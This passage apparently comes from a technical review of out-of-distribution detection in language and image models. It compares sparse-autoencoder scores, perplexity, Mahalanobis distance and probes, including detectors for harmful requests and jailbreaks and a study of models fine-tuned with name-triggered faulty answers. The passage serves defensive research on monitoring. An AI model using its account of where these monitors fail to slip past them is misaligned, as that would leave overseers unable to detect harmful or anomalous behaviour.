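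Suppose the permitted topic is football, and a latent for league matches is among the ten at layer 12 in 1,000 texts. Each text adds ten pairs, so N(i) is 10,000. If a latent for final scores follows in 600 of those texts, its probability with α = 1 and D = 16,384 is 601/26,384, which gives a score of 3.8. A latent for tax law that never followed the league latent has a probability of 1/26,384 and a score of 10.2.

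If the latent at layer 12 never occurred in the permitted texts, N(i) is zero and every pair that starts from it scores only 9.7. Oddly, this makes a completely new latent look slightly less surprising than a new pairing with a common one, and a smaller α widens the gap.

Counting pairs of latents lets the detector flag unusual combinations that the energy score misses, such as dragons and tax returns in the same input. But a pair is weak evidence about the model's computation. Because the detector averages over tokens, the two latents may come from different words. The residual stream also carries much of its content from one layer to the next, so both latents may represent the same content.

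To test whether pairs help, Shaheen and Mendelson used a simpler score based on whether a latent, pair or triple had ever occurred in the permitted texts. Over 12 comparisons, the average AUROC was 0.845 for single latents, 0.916 for pairs and 0.913 for triples. Some of the gain from pairs may come from frequency, because a latent that occurs in only a few permitted texts has few recorded partners. A score that weighted single latents by frequency would be a fairer comparison.

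### How well it flags off-topic text

The main baseline is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability the original model assigns to a text with the probability assigned by a copy fine-tuned on the permitted topic. It also needs no off-topic examples, but it requires fine-tuning and running a second model.

| Normal text | Text to flag | SAE pairs, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | SAE pairs, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
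|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (internet discussion posts) | SST-2 (film review sentences) | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (sentence pairs) | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.917 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| One AG News category | The other three categories (mean of four runs) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
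| ROSTD, permitted requests | Its other requests | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS, five kinds of request | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds of request | Its out-of-scope requests | 0.739 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.849 |

The SAE method has the highest AUROC only on AG News, where it leads by a wide margin. On the other datasets, it can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the IMDB reviews with the 2B model, it has to flag 62% of the normal newsgroup posts, compared with 0.7% for the likelihood ratio. With the 9B model, however, the SAE method produces fewer false alarms on ROSTD (21% against 26%) and CLINC150 (48% against 64%).

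Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the weak CLINC150 result to latents that are too coarse to tell 150 specific intents apart. The intents may also be so varied that most latents activate on at least some of them. If so, the method would perform even worse with the model's pretraining data as the reference distribution, because that data is much more varied.

Some errors on AG News are reasonable. When business was the permitted category, the science and technology articles that looked most normal were mostly about earnings and markets, such as a report of Intel's higher profits. The paper uses pairs of latents to explain these articles' low scores, but it selected the pairs with the highest −log p. Those pairs made each article look most unusual, so they can't explain why its total score was low.

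SAE latents suit this kind of counting better than raw activations. When one of the alternative sequence models used the 32 strongest entries at each layer, the AUROC on AG News was 0.906 for latents and 0.753 for raw activations. But raw activations are dense and spread information over many coordinates, so keeping only 32 puts them at a severe disadvantage.

This evidence supports the separability claim only for a chosen topic. A detector fitted to business news should flag a sports report, even though sports reports are ordinary inputs for Gemma.

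### Local sparsity and harmful text

Harmful requests are harder to describe by topic because they can concern almost anything. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) used harmless examples as the reference distribution. They fitted detectors to examples drawn from a pool of about 206,000 for each of six models, then tried to flag requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks from eight attack methods. They also trained their SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, only on harmless inputs. A typical SAE had 16,384 latents, about 100 of which were active on an average input.

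Ordinary sparsity means that each input activates few latents. *Local sparsity* means that similar inputs also activate mostly the same ones. To define it, take all the harmless inputs x′ within some distance of an input x, and collect every latent that is active on at least one of them. The average size of this collection is

s = E |⋃ φ(x′)|

where φ(x′) is the set of latents active on x′. Local sparsity holds if s is much smaller than the total number of latents. For example, 50 neighbours with 100 active latents each could activate up to 5,000 between them, but might activate only 200 if they share most of them. A detector would then need to learn what is normal for 200 latents instead of 16,384, which should take far fewer examples.

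Chen and colleagues support this with an indirect measure, the number of independent directions needed to capture 90% of the variation in the latents. For Llama 3 8B, that number was 72 across all the harmless data. Within groups of similar inputs, using only each group's most frequent latents, the median was 22.

Their simpler detector has three steps:

1. It sorts the harmless examples into groups with similar latents and stores each group's average, μ.
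2. It selects the latents that are active most often over all the harmless data, and calls this set M.
3. It finds the group average nearest to a new input and adds up the differences for the selected latents: Σⱼ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, with j running over M.

This is almost the opposite of a rarity score. A latent that is never active on harmless text would not normally be in M, so it can affect the score only by changing which group is nearest. The detector keeps only the most frequent latents, which Shaheen and Mendelson discard, and flags an input when those latents are unusually strong or weak. That fits the familiarity hypothesis better than the idea of a dedicated latent for unfamiliarity.

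A second detector learns a separate selection of latents for each group, along with small adjustments to the SAE, and uses the reconstruction error as its score. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the simpler detector had an average AUROC of 0.904, and this one had 0.909. A Gaussian mixture, which fits several normal distributions to the raw activations, reached 0.903, and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.893. These differences are small, and the best method varied from model to model.

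Even the detectors with the best of these AUROCs miss many harmful inputs. On Llama 3 8B, the simpler detector had an AUROC of 0.937 but caught only 46% of harmful inputs at a 5% false positive rate. A linear probe trained with harmful examples caught over 90%.

It is also unclear how much the result depends on the sparsity being *local*. When Chen and colleagues selected the most frequent latents separately for each group, the average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. Dropping the selection made almost no difference on three of the five larger models, but lowered the AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss 20B and 0.090 on Gemma 4 26B. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. This claim is hard to test if any successful method that wasn't designed to exploit local sparsity is assumed to do so implicitly.

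The detectors may also be partly recognising refusals, because the activations come from the last token of the model's own reply. All six models are instruction-tuned, and such models often refuse harmful requests. Comparing harmful requests that the model refused with ones it answered would help show how much this matters.

The most revealing test added two new kinds of harmless text, everyday sentence completions and ordinary helpful conversations, to the inputs that the detector should accept. The simpler detector's AUROC then ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. It was below 0.5 on three of them, meaning harmful inputs usually scored lower than harmless ones. This makes the score a poor measure of harm, though it isn't really a mistake for an OOD detector, because the new harmless text was missing from its reference distribution.

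Chen and colleagues largely fixed this by rescaling the score within each group, using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. This raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. But the rescaling uses labelled harmful examples, so the result no longer measures what a detector can achieve with normal examples alone. On Llama 3 8B, harmful text and new harmless text were concentrated in different groups, so the rescaling may mostly be identifying which groups tend to contain harmful text.

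The paper also proves a theorem about the simpler detector, where error means disagreement with the ideal detector of the same form, fitted to unlimited harmless data. With K groups of similar size, n harmless examples and at most s selected latents that vary within a group, part of this error shrinks roughly as √(Ks/n). Local sparsity alone can't guarantee that the ideal detector would catch harmful inputs, because that depends on what those inputs are like.

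### Unusual reasoning on ordinary questions

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs on which a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, even if the text seems normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests SAE latents, among many other measures, for detecting such inputs.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on simple questions, including arithmetic and the populations of cities. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named one of 16 characters who behave like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it named one of 16 who behave like "Bob". The detectors were trained on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested on picking out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with names that weren't in their training data.

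One of the SAE scores counts the latents that are active on a test prompt but were never active on the trusted ones. Another measures the distance from the trusted average as if all latents were independent:

Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of latent i on the trusted prompts. A latent that was never active there has σᵢ = 0, so this score needs a minimum value for σᵢ, just as the energy score needs a minimum for p.

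No detector, with or without an SAE, was effective across all models and tasks. For Llama, the average AUROCs on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. For comparison, EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update* gives an average of 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's raw activations. Tasks that were hard for one detector tended to be hard for the others, and performance closely followed how well a linear boundary could separate the two kinds of prompt. This suggests that the choice of detector mattered less than whether the activations differed clearly.

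EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that more mechanistic methods, based on the estimated effects of a model's components on its answer, did not consistently beat methods that use only activations.

The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they were trained on the base models, before the faulty rules existed. Goldowsky-Dill's objection about missing training examples applies here. SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models might do better, although including Bob-like prompts in their training text would make the test easier.

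The test also shows that a detector's reference distribution can be far from the model's. Both models saw many Bob-like prompts during fine-tuning, so these prompts were in distribution for the models and unusual only relative to the detectors' reference data. A real familiarity feature might therefore not respond to them.

A detector trained only on normal examples also can't distinguish differences that matter from those that don't. In one science dataset, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". A detector fitted to the easy questions could flag every hard one as unusual, regardless of who is named in the prompt. The detectors for harmful text had the same problem with new harmless conversations.

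### What image models add

Researchers know what data image classifiers were trained on. Three recent studies use ImageNet as the reference distribution and also train their SAEs on it, so the same data is in-distribution for both the classifier and the SAE.

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, studied a vision transformer, which summarises each image in one special token. They trained a top-k SAE on this token, with 7,680 latents of which 128 are active at a time. For each of the 1,000 classes, they stored the average strength of every latent and selected the 15% of latents with the highest averages. They score a new image by comparing its pattern over these latents with that of its predicted class:

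Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is latent i's share of the image's total activation over the selected latents, and Qᵢ is its share in the class average. Suppose three latents have class-average shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An image with the same shares scores zero, while one with shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 0.17.

The method's average AUROC over five sets of OOD images was 0.873, just behind the best of 12 other detectors at 0.876. When the threshold accepted 95% of normal images, the method wrongly accepted 41% of the OOD ones, the lowest share of any detector tested. On a different transformer design, its AUROC was 0.860, against 0.884 for the best alternative.

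Oh and colleagues found that OOD images activate the main latents of their predicted class, but more weakly than normal images do, which agrees with the familiarity hypothesis. The score doesn't measure this overall weakness, though, because it compares only each latent's share of the activation. It depends on how evenly the activation is spread over the latents, and the spread is more even for OOD images.

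They chose a top-k SAE because an L1 SAE might react to new inputs with many faint activations, which would blur the pattern. Suresh and colleagues' count of active latents relies on this extra activity, so the same SAE is unlikely to be ideal for both approaches.

Karmacharya and colleagues compared patterns at several layers instead of one. On a vision transformer, their SAE method averaged an AUROC of 0.924, against 0.894 for the best established detector. Much of that lead comes from handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and medical scans, which look nothing like most of ImageNet. On the five datasets that Oh and colleagues also used, the lead is only about 0.014. On an older convolutional network, the SAE method did worse than the best alternatives on the two datasets closest to ImageNet, scoring 0.643 against 0.725 and 0.784 against 0.819.

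Using several layers improved detection on every dataset, and the best layer depended on the kind of shift. Corrupted photographs stood out from normal ones in earlier layers but largely overlapped with them in the last layer. An AI model also judged that the labels of active latents fitted normal images more often than OOD ones. Some of this difference is inevitable, because the labels were written to describe ImageNet images.

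Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, focus on near-OOD images, which activate the main features of their predicted class much as normal images do, so looking for weak activation of familiar features does little to identify them. For each class, they take the 16 latents with the highest average activation and use their decoder directions to define a 16-dimensional subspace of activation space. They measure how far a new image lies from the class average in this subspace, relative to the class's normal variation, without using the image's own latents. They then add this distance, at half weight, to an existing detector's score.

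Near-OOD AUROC improved in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven classifiers. It rose from 0.799 to 0.811 with a strong version of Mahalanobis distance on the vision transformer. Sixteen random latents gave essentially no improvement, so the choice of directions matters. But useful directions don't have to come from an SAE. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which each class varies most, did slightly better on two of the three main classifiers and worse on the third.

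Shin and Kim also found that two images of the same class share only about 9% of the latents active on either image, or roughly five of the 32 active on each. A class can have a stable average pattern even though few of its members closely resemble it. Detectors that compare a single text with an average could face the same problem.

### From images to text

The choice of layer probably matters for text too. Tsuji and colleagues found neurons that help with typos mainly in the early middle layers of Gemma 2, so a detector for misspellings may need different layers from a detector for unfamiliar subjects. Near-OOD inputs also seem hard to detect in text, since Shaheen and Mendelson's method did much better on film reviews than on CLINC150.

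The classes do not carry over to language models, so Chen and colleagues replace them with groups of similar text. These groups depend on how many are chosen and how similarity is measured. An unfamiliar text may also happen to fit one of the groups and so look normal.

The image studies support the separability claim for a classifier's own training distribution, a case the text studies don't test. The image studies provide little evidence for the representation claim because each score compares whole patterns, and none of them tests the use claim.

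## Do sparse features do better than simpler measures?

Only one test seems to have examined this directly on text unfamiliar to the model itself. In that test, an SAE score did much better than output entropy and slightly better than Mahalanobis distance. The test did not include perplexity, which may be the strongest alternative. When researchers have labelled examples of what they want to detect, linear probes on raw activations usually do at least as well as SAE latents.

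### The alternatives

Perplexity needs no access to activations. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

so it is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually occur. Output entropy measures how spread out the predictions were, whatever came next.

Perplexity and entropy can differ a lot on a typo. Suppose a model that reads one character at a time has seen "drago" and gives "n" a probability of 99.9%. The entropy is about 0.01, whether the text continues as "dragon" or "dragom". If the model gives "m" a probability of 0.01%, the loss is 9.2 on "m" and 0.001 on "n". Entropy would rise only afterwards, if the typo left the model unsure how the text continues.

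*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an activation x lies from the normal average μ:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance of the normal activations, so the same distance counts for more in directions where those activations vary little. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) computes this measure on a model's final-layer activations, using safe conversations as the normal data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats the distance as a signal of familiarity, not of confidence in an answer. It also describes a relative version, which subtracts the input's distance to a broad corpus in order to separate text that is new to the task from text that is rare everywhere. This correction makes little sense when the reference distribution is the model's pretraining data,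 because there is no broader corpus to compare against.

A detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) reconstructs an activation from the k directions along which in-distribution activations vary most, and uses the squared reconstruction error as its score. Let aᵢ be the activation's distance from the mean along principal direction i, and vᵢ the variance of in-distribution activations along that direction. The PCA score is Σᵢ aᵢ² over the directions left out, while the squared Mahalanobis distance is Σᵢ aᵢ²/vᵢ over all directions.

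PCA error misses activations that are extreme along a high-variance direction that PCA keeps. Suppose activations vary along two directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and PCA keeps only the first. An activation 50 units from the mean along the first direction has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25 but a PCA error of zero. For an activation 10 units from the mean along the second direction, the squared Mahalanobis distance and the squared PCA error are both 100.

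A non-sparse autoencoder with a narrow middle layer and no nonlinear steps can do no better than use the same k directions as PCA.

All these methods can work with normal examples alone, whereas a linear probe also needs labelled examples of whatever it should detect. A probe trained on typos may therefore not help detect contract law.

### Detection against a model's own pretraining data

*AP-OOD* (2026) tests several of these measures on Pythia-160M, using text from the Pile, the model's pretraining data, as the reference distribution. The paper's own method replaces the plain average over a text's tokens with attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others. The table shows AUROCs for five sets of OOD text.

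| OOD text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| Covid | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
| Clinical | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Twitter | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |

Perplexity is a strong baseline here. It beats Mahalanobis distance on four of the five sets, and its mean is also higher than those of distance to the nearest normal examples (0.653) and a network that learns a compact region around them (0.693). But it is no better than guessing on the reports, perhaps because they are formulaic and therefore easy to predict.

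The Mahalanobis result on 4chan is well below 0.5, so those posts usually looked *more* typical than text from the Pile. A single average is probably a poor summary of a corpus as varied as the Pile.

Attention pooling has the highest mean AUROC, but to catch 95% of the OOD texts it wrongly flags 56% of normal ones, compared with 59% for perplexity. The comparison doesn't include an SAE, although it uses Pythia-160m, the same model in which the earlier SAE study counted extra latents on shuffled text.

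### The energy score against entropy and Mahalanobis distance

Suresh and colleagues used their small TinyStories model to measure how well the energy score and two alternatives each separated clean stories from corrupted ones.

| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Output entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

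The energy score performs best at both levels, and its lead over Mahalanobis distance is larger on the harder task. This is evidence in its favour, but it covers only one small model and one kind of shift. The lead could also depend on how one computes the Mahalanobis distance, such as for each token or for the text's average activation.

Entropy is a weak baseline for typos because it doesn't depend on which character actually came next. Perplexity would directly reflect every wrong character, so it would probably do much better. Suresh and colleagues also don't compare the energy score with PCA or a non-sparse autoencoder, so, as with reconstruction error, we can't tell from their results whether the energy score's lead comes from sparsity.

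The closest test of sparsity itself comes from image models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs and tested them on the same classes in new styles. With the image model DINOv2, using SAE latents instead of the original activations raised accuracy from 58.2% to 61.8% on deliberately difficult photographs, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions. SAEs trained without the sparsity penalty gave results similar to those from the original activations, so the penalty seems to contribute to both the gain and the loss. But this task is to classify unusual images correctly, and a representation that ignores a change of style might help with that while making the change harder to detect.

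### What the correlations show

Suresh and colleagues also argue that the energy score measures something different from entropy and Mahalanobis distance. When 20% of words contain typos, its correlations with them are only 0.09 and −0.07, respectively. When 80% do, the correlations rise to 0.43 and 0.66.

A low correlation with Mahalanobis distance doesn't make a score a better detector, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with it. Two excellent detectors must be correlated on a mixture of clean and corrupted text, because both give high scores to the corrupted text.

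We can estimate how much of the correlation comes from this. Suppose half the texts are clean, and two scores are unrelated among the clean texts and also among the corrupted ones. If typos raise the scores by d₁ and d₂ standard deviations, the correlation over all the texts is

r = (d₁d₂/4) / √((1 + d₁²/4)(1 + d₂²/4))

If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, each AUROC implies a value of d. For the energy score, d is about 1.3 at 20% typos and 4.4 at 80%. The next table compares the correlations predicted from these values with the reported ones.

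| Pair of scores | 20% typos: predicted | 20% typos: reported | 80% typos: predicted | 80% typos: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and entropy | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Energy and Mahalanobis | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Entropy and Mahalanobis | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Five of the six predictions are within 0.1 of the reported value, so the correlations seem to rise mostly because all three scores get better at detecting typos. The exception is the prediction for the energy score and Mahalanobis distance at 20% typos. Their reported correlation of −0.07 would require a correlation of about −0.4 within each group, and it isn't clear why it would be negative.

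Low correlation is also useful because detectors that make different errors can work better together. If the energy score and Mahalanobis distance were unrelated within each group, their best weighted sum would have an AUROC of about 0.87 at 20% typos, compared with 0.815 for the energy score alone. Suresh and colleagues don't report a combined score. The two scores are on different scales, but *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* combines perplexity and Mahalanobis distance by converting each score to a percentile of its values on the training data and averaging the percentiles.

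### Choosing text for fine-tuning

The energy score also seems to be the best of the three for choosing corrupted stories to train on, but by less than it appears from the reported percentages. Suresh and colleagues repeated their ten-group fine-tuning experiment, ranking the stories by each score in turn. They report each group's final loss as a percentage of the lowest-scoring group's. The best group's loss was 96.8% with the energy score, 98.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 99.7% with entropy.

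The paper concludes that the energy score gives a lower loss at every level. But each percentage is relative to that method's own lowest group, so the columns aren't directly comparable. A method could look good because its lowest group was unusually unhelpful, even if its best group was ordinary.

A fairer comparison measures each method's best group against the average over all ten groups. This average should be about the same for all three methods because they divide the same stories. The best group's loss is 1.0% below average for the energy score, 0.6% for Mahalanobis distance and 0.2% for entropy. The energy score still leads, but its advantage over Mahalanobis distance is only about 0.4% of the loss.

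### Latents and probes on answerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether latents chosen on one kind of text still work on others. They studied whether a question is answerable, a property related to familiarity. They used instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and public SAEs with about 131,000 latents. They picked the latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They also trained linear probes on the same data.

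On other SQuAD questions, the best latents at layer 31 had an accuracy of about 0.8 and the probes about 0.9. Results on other datasets varied widely. Several latents and the probe did well on equations such as "n / v =", where the prompt either gave both values or left one out. On another set of passages, a few latents matched the probe. Both methods did poorly on yes-or-no questions. The probe also did poorly on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, but some latents did much better.

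The celebrity questions come closest to testing familiarity, since they depend on whether the model knows the person. Otherwise, answerability is different from familiarity, because an ordinary passage may not contain the answer.

The failures came partly from the search for latents. At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but these were not the ones they had found using SQuAD. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single latent. A familiarity latent could likewise exist but be hard to find using only one kind of unfamiliar text.

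### Larger tests of latents as classifiers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares probes on SAE latents with five standard methods, including linear probes and classifiers on principal components, across 113 classification tasks, mostly using Gemma 2 9B. It tests whether researchers who choose the method that does best on validation data get better test results when SAE probes are among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was chosen on 14 tasks, and including it as an option slightly lowered the average AUROC.

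The study then tests harder conditions in which latents might have an advantage. It reduces the training data to as few as two examples and makes one class as rare as 5%, but SAE probes add no meaningful benefit on average. They also do worse than a standard probe when training labels are wrong, and often when the test inputs differ from the training data.

One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A latent that seems to represent unfamiliar text could similarly fail to transfer to other kinds of unfamiliar text.

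Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, expected sparse probes to do well on new kinds of harmful request. They thought a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested them on different datasets and two unseen jailbreaks.

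The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts, and the best single latent did worse. Probes with at least five latents were nearly perfect on the original kinds of prompt but transferred less well to the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data helped but didn't close the gap. The SAE also lost some information, since probes on its reconstructed activations did slightly worse than probes on the originals.

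The team concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed for this task, and shifted its attention to other research. It left open whether the SAE missed a concept the model represents or whether "harmful intent" isn't a basic concept for the model. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs find the right concepts. Even if an SAE recovered every concept perfectly, a classifier that uses only a few of them might not transfer better than an ordinary probe. This seems right, so poor transfer is weak evidence that SAEs miss the model's concepts. It still counts against using a few latents as a practical detector.

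### Why one study favours latents

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested latents on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages, again with Gemma 2 models. Latents usually beat both raw activations and word counts, with F1 scores above 0.8. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught, and 1 is perfect.)

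The methods differ in important ways:

| Study | SAE input | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heindrich and colleagues | Mainly single latents at the last token | Linear probe | Probe better on the original dataset, mixed on others |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* | Mainly 16 or 128 latents at the last token | Five standard methods at the last token | Standard methods better on average |
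| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 latents, usually the maximum over tokens | Linear probe | Probe better, especially on new prompts |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All latents, summed over every token | Linear probe at the last token | Latents better |

Gallifant and colleagues summed each latent's activations over the whole text, then recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Their classifier therefore had information from every token, while the probe on raw activations used only the last token. If a toxic phrase occurs early in a long message, the last token's activations may contain little information about it.

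*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* shows how much a comparison can depend on which tokens each method uses. When both methods were limited to the last token, SAE probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the maximum of each latent over all tokens. It fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could also use every token, through a probe that learns how to weight them.

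Performance also depends on how many latents are used. When Gallifant and colleagues varied the amount of training data for toxicity detection, F1 was 0.85 to 0.90 with all latents, 0.80 to 0.85 with raw activations and 0.75 to 0.80 with a small selection of latents. The small selection did worse than raw activations, as in the negative studies. For transfer between languages, small selections scored higher on average than the full set, but their best score was lower.

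The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the disagreement. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* finds no average benefit from SAE probes at any training size from 2 to 1,024 examples, while Gallifant and colleagues found that their SAE method kept its lead as they reduced the data. The most likely explanation is that their SAE method used the whole text and their baseline didn't.

### What sparsity could add

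An SAE could help explain why a detector flagged a text. In the energy score, each active latent adds its own term, so a reviewer can see which latents contributed most. Mahalanobis distance also splits into terms, one for each principal direction, but these directions often mix several properties.

Perplexity can also help explain a result, because the tokens to which the model assigned low probability can be marked. For "dragom", this is probably clearer than a list of latents. But in cleanly written contract law, each word may be only mildly improbable, so a latent for legal language would be more informative.

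Such explanations depend on accurate labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The SAE's reconstruction error is even harder to interpret, because it consists of what the latents don't capture.

SAEs have also helped researchers notice differences they weren't looking for. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so they removed this and other formatting differences before training their probes. Removing them probably helped the ordinary probe as well, so the later comparison understates what the SAE contributed. An OOD benchmark could easily have similar flaws, and an SAE from a different model could help find them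 because the flaws are in the data.

Simpler methods can lead to some of the same discoveries. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a latent that separated human text from ChatGPT text mainly by responding to punctuation. This led the researchers to discover that the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop. They reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. The SAE's advantage is that it can separate several differences that a probe combines in one direction.

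In another case, a latent for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels in a standard grammar dataset. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences contradicted about 25% of the dataset's labels. An ordinary probe also suggested that some labels were wrong, but on the mislabelled sentences the latent matched the corrected labels considerably more often. The probe was trained on the faulty labels, and the SAE was not. Latents learned without labels could be useful for unfamiliar text, where reliable labels are also scarce.

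Marks thinks sparse features are most useful for removing a misleading signal when no labelled data isolates it. For example, if a detector flagged contracts because of their numbered clauses, researchers could remove the latent for numbering and check whether the detector still flagged them. The gains have been modest so far. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another.

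Researchers could combine the two methods by using an SAE to find an unexpected kind of unfamiliar text, collecting examples of it, and then training a linear probe to detect it more accurately.

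## Could the scores be measuring something other than unfamiliarity to the model?

An SAE score depends on the text, the model and the SAE, so it can rise for reasons that have little to do with what the model was trained on. The text may differ from the SAE's training data but not from the model's, or it may be longer or contain rarer words. SAEs also have known faults that affect their latents and their errors. These explanations mostly leave the separability claim intact, because the scores still differ, but they make a high score weaker evidence that the input is unfamiliar to the model.

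### Text that is unfamiliar to the SAE

An SAE learns to reconstruct the model's activations on the SAE's training text. That text is also the reference distribution for the energy score, because the typical error s and the latent frequencies pᵢ both come from it. Text that is common in the model's training data but rare in the SAE's could therefore get a high score.

In the Llama experiment, the scores could reflect unfamiliarity to the SAE rather than to Llama. Goodfire trained the SAE on chat logs, and Suresh and colleagues applied it to children's stories. Llama has surely seen many children's stories, but if the SAE saw few, a threshold set on chat logs might flag ordinary ones. Clean stories had a mean energy score of 771.8, but the paper gives no score for the chat logs, so we can't tell whether 771.8 is high by comparison.

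The comparison between clean and misspelled stories is safer, because both versions go through the same SAE and any constant penalty for stories cancels out. But a fairy tale with typos in 80% of its words is presumably new to the SAE as well as to the model. The TinyStories experiment can't separate the two explanations either, because the model and its SAEs learned from the same text and typos were new to both.

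Results from longer texts suggest that unfamiliarity to the SAE can raise both parts of the energy score. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using only the first 1,024 tokens of each document. They then tested middle-layer SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens, a length that Llama itself can handle. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the average squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active latents per token rose from 50 to 55. (These began as top-k SAEs, but the team replaced the fixed count with a threshold after training, so the count can vary.)

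These increases are about as large as the ones typos caused in Llama, where the count rose by up to 10.2%. The SAE may not have caused all of the increase on long documents. Those documents came from a different collection, and activations late in a document may contain more information because more text precedes them.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separately measured the effects of changing the text and changing the model. They trained SAEs on web text, using six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. When they switched the text to chat logs from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5%. When they also switched to the chat versions of the models, it rose by another 2–3%, so the change of text mattered more than the change of model. Goodfire used the same chat logs, so a similar loss seems likely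 in the opposite direction, from chat logs to web text.

The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, because their SAEs reconstructed chat logs almost as well as web text. Galichin and colleagues suggest that Qwen's base models had already trained on a lot of conversation. If so, this result counts against the SAE explanation, because chat logs were as new to the Qwen SAEs as to the others, and the difference was that Qwen had trained on similar text. The reconstruction error would then depend on the model's training data, as a familiarity score should. However, nobody has tested this account, and Qwen's activations might be easy to reconstruct for an unrelated reason.

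Fine-tuning also affects scores that use latent frequencies. On identical web text, the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 for about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For those tokens, only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues also listed the 64 latents most associated with harmful rather than harmless instructions in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The two lists shared only five latents.

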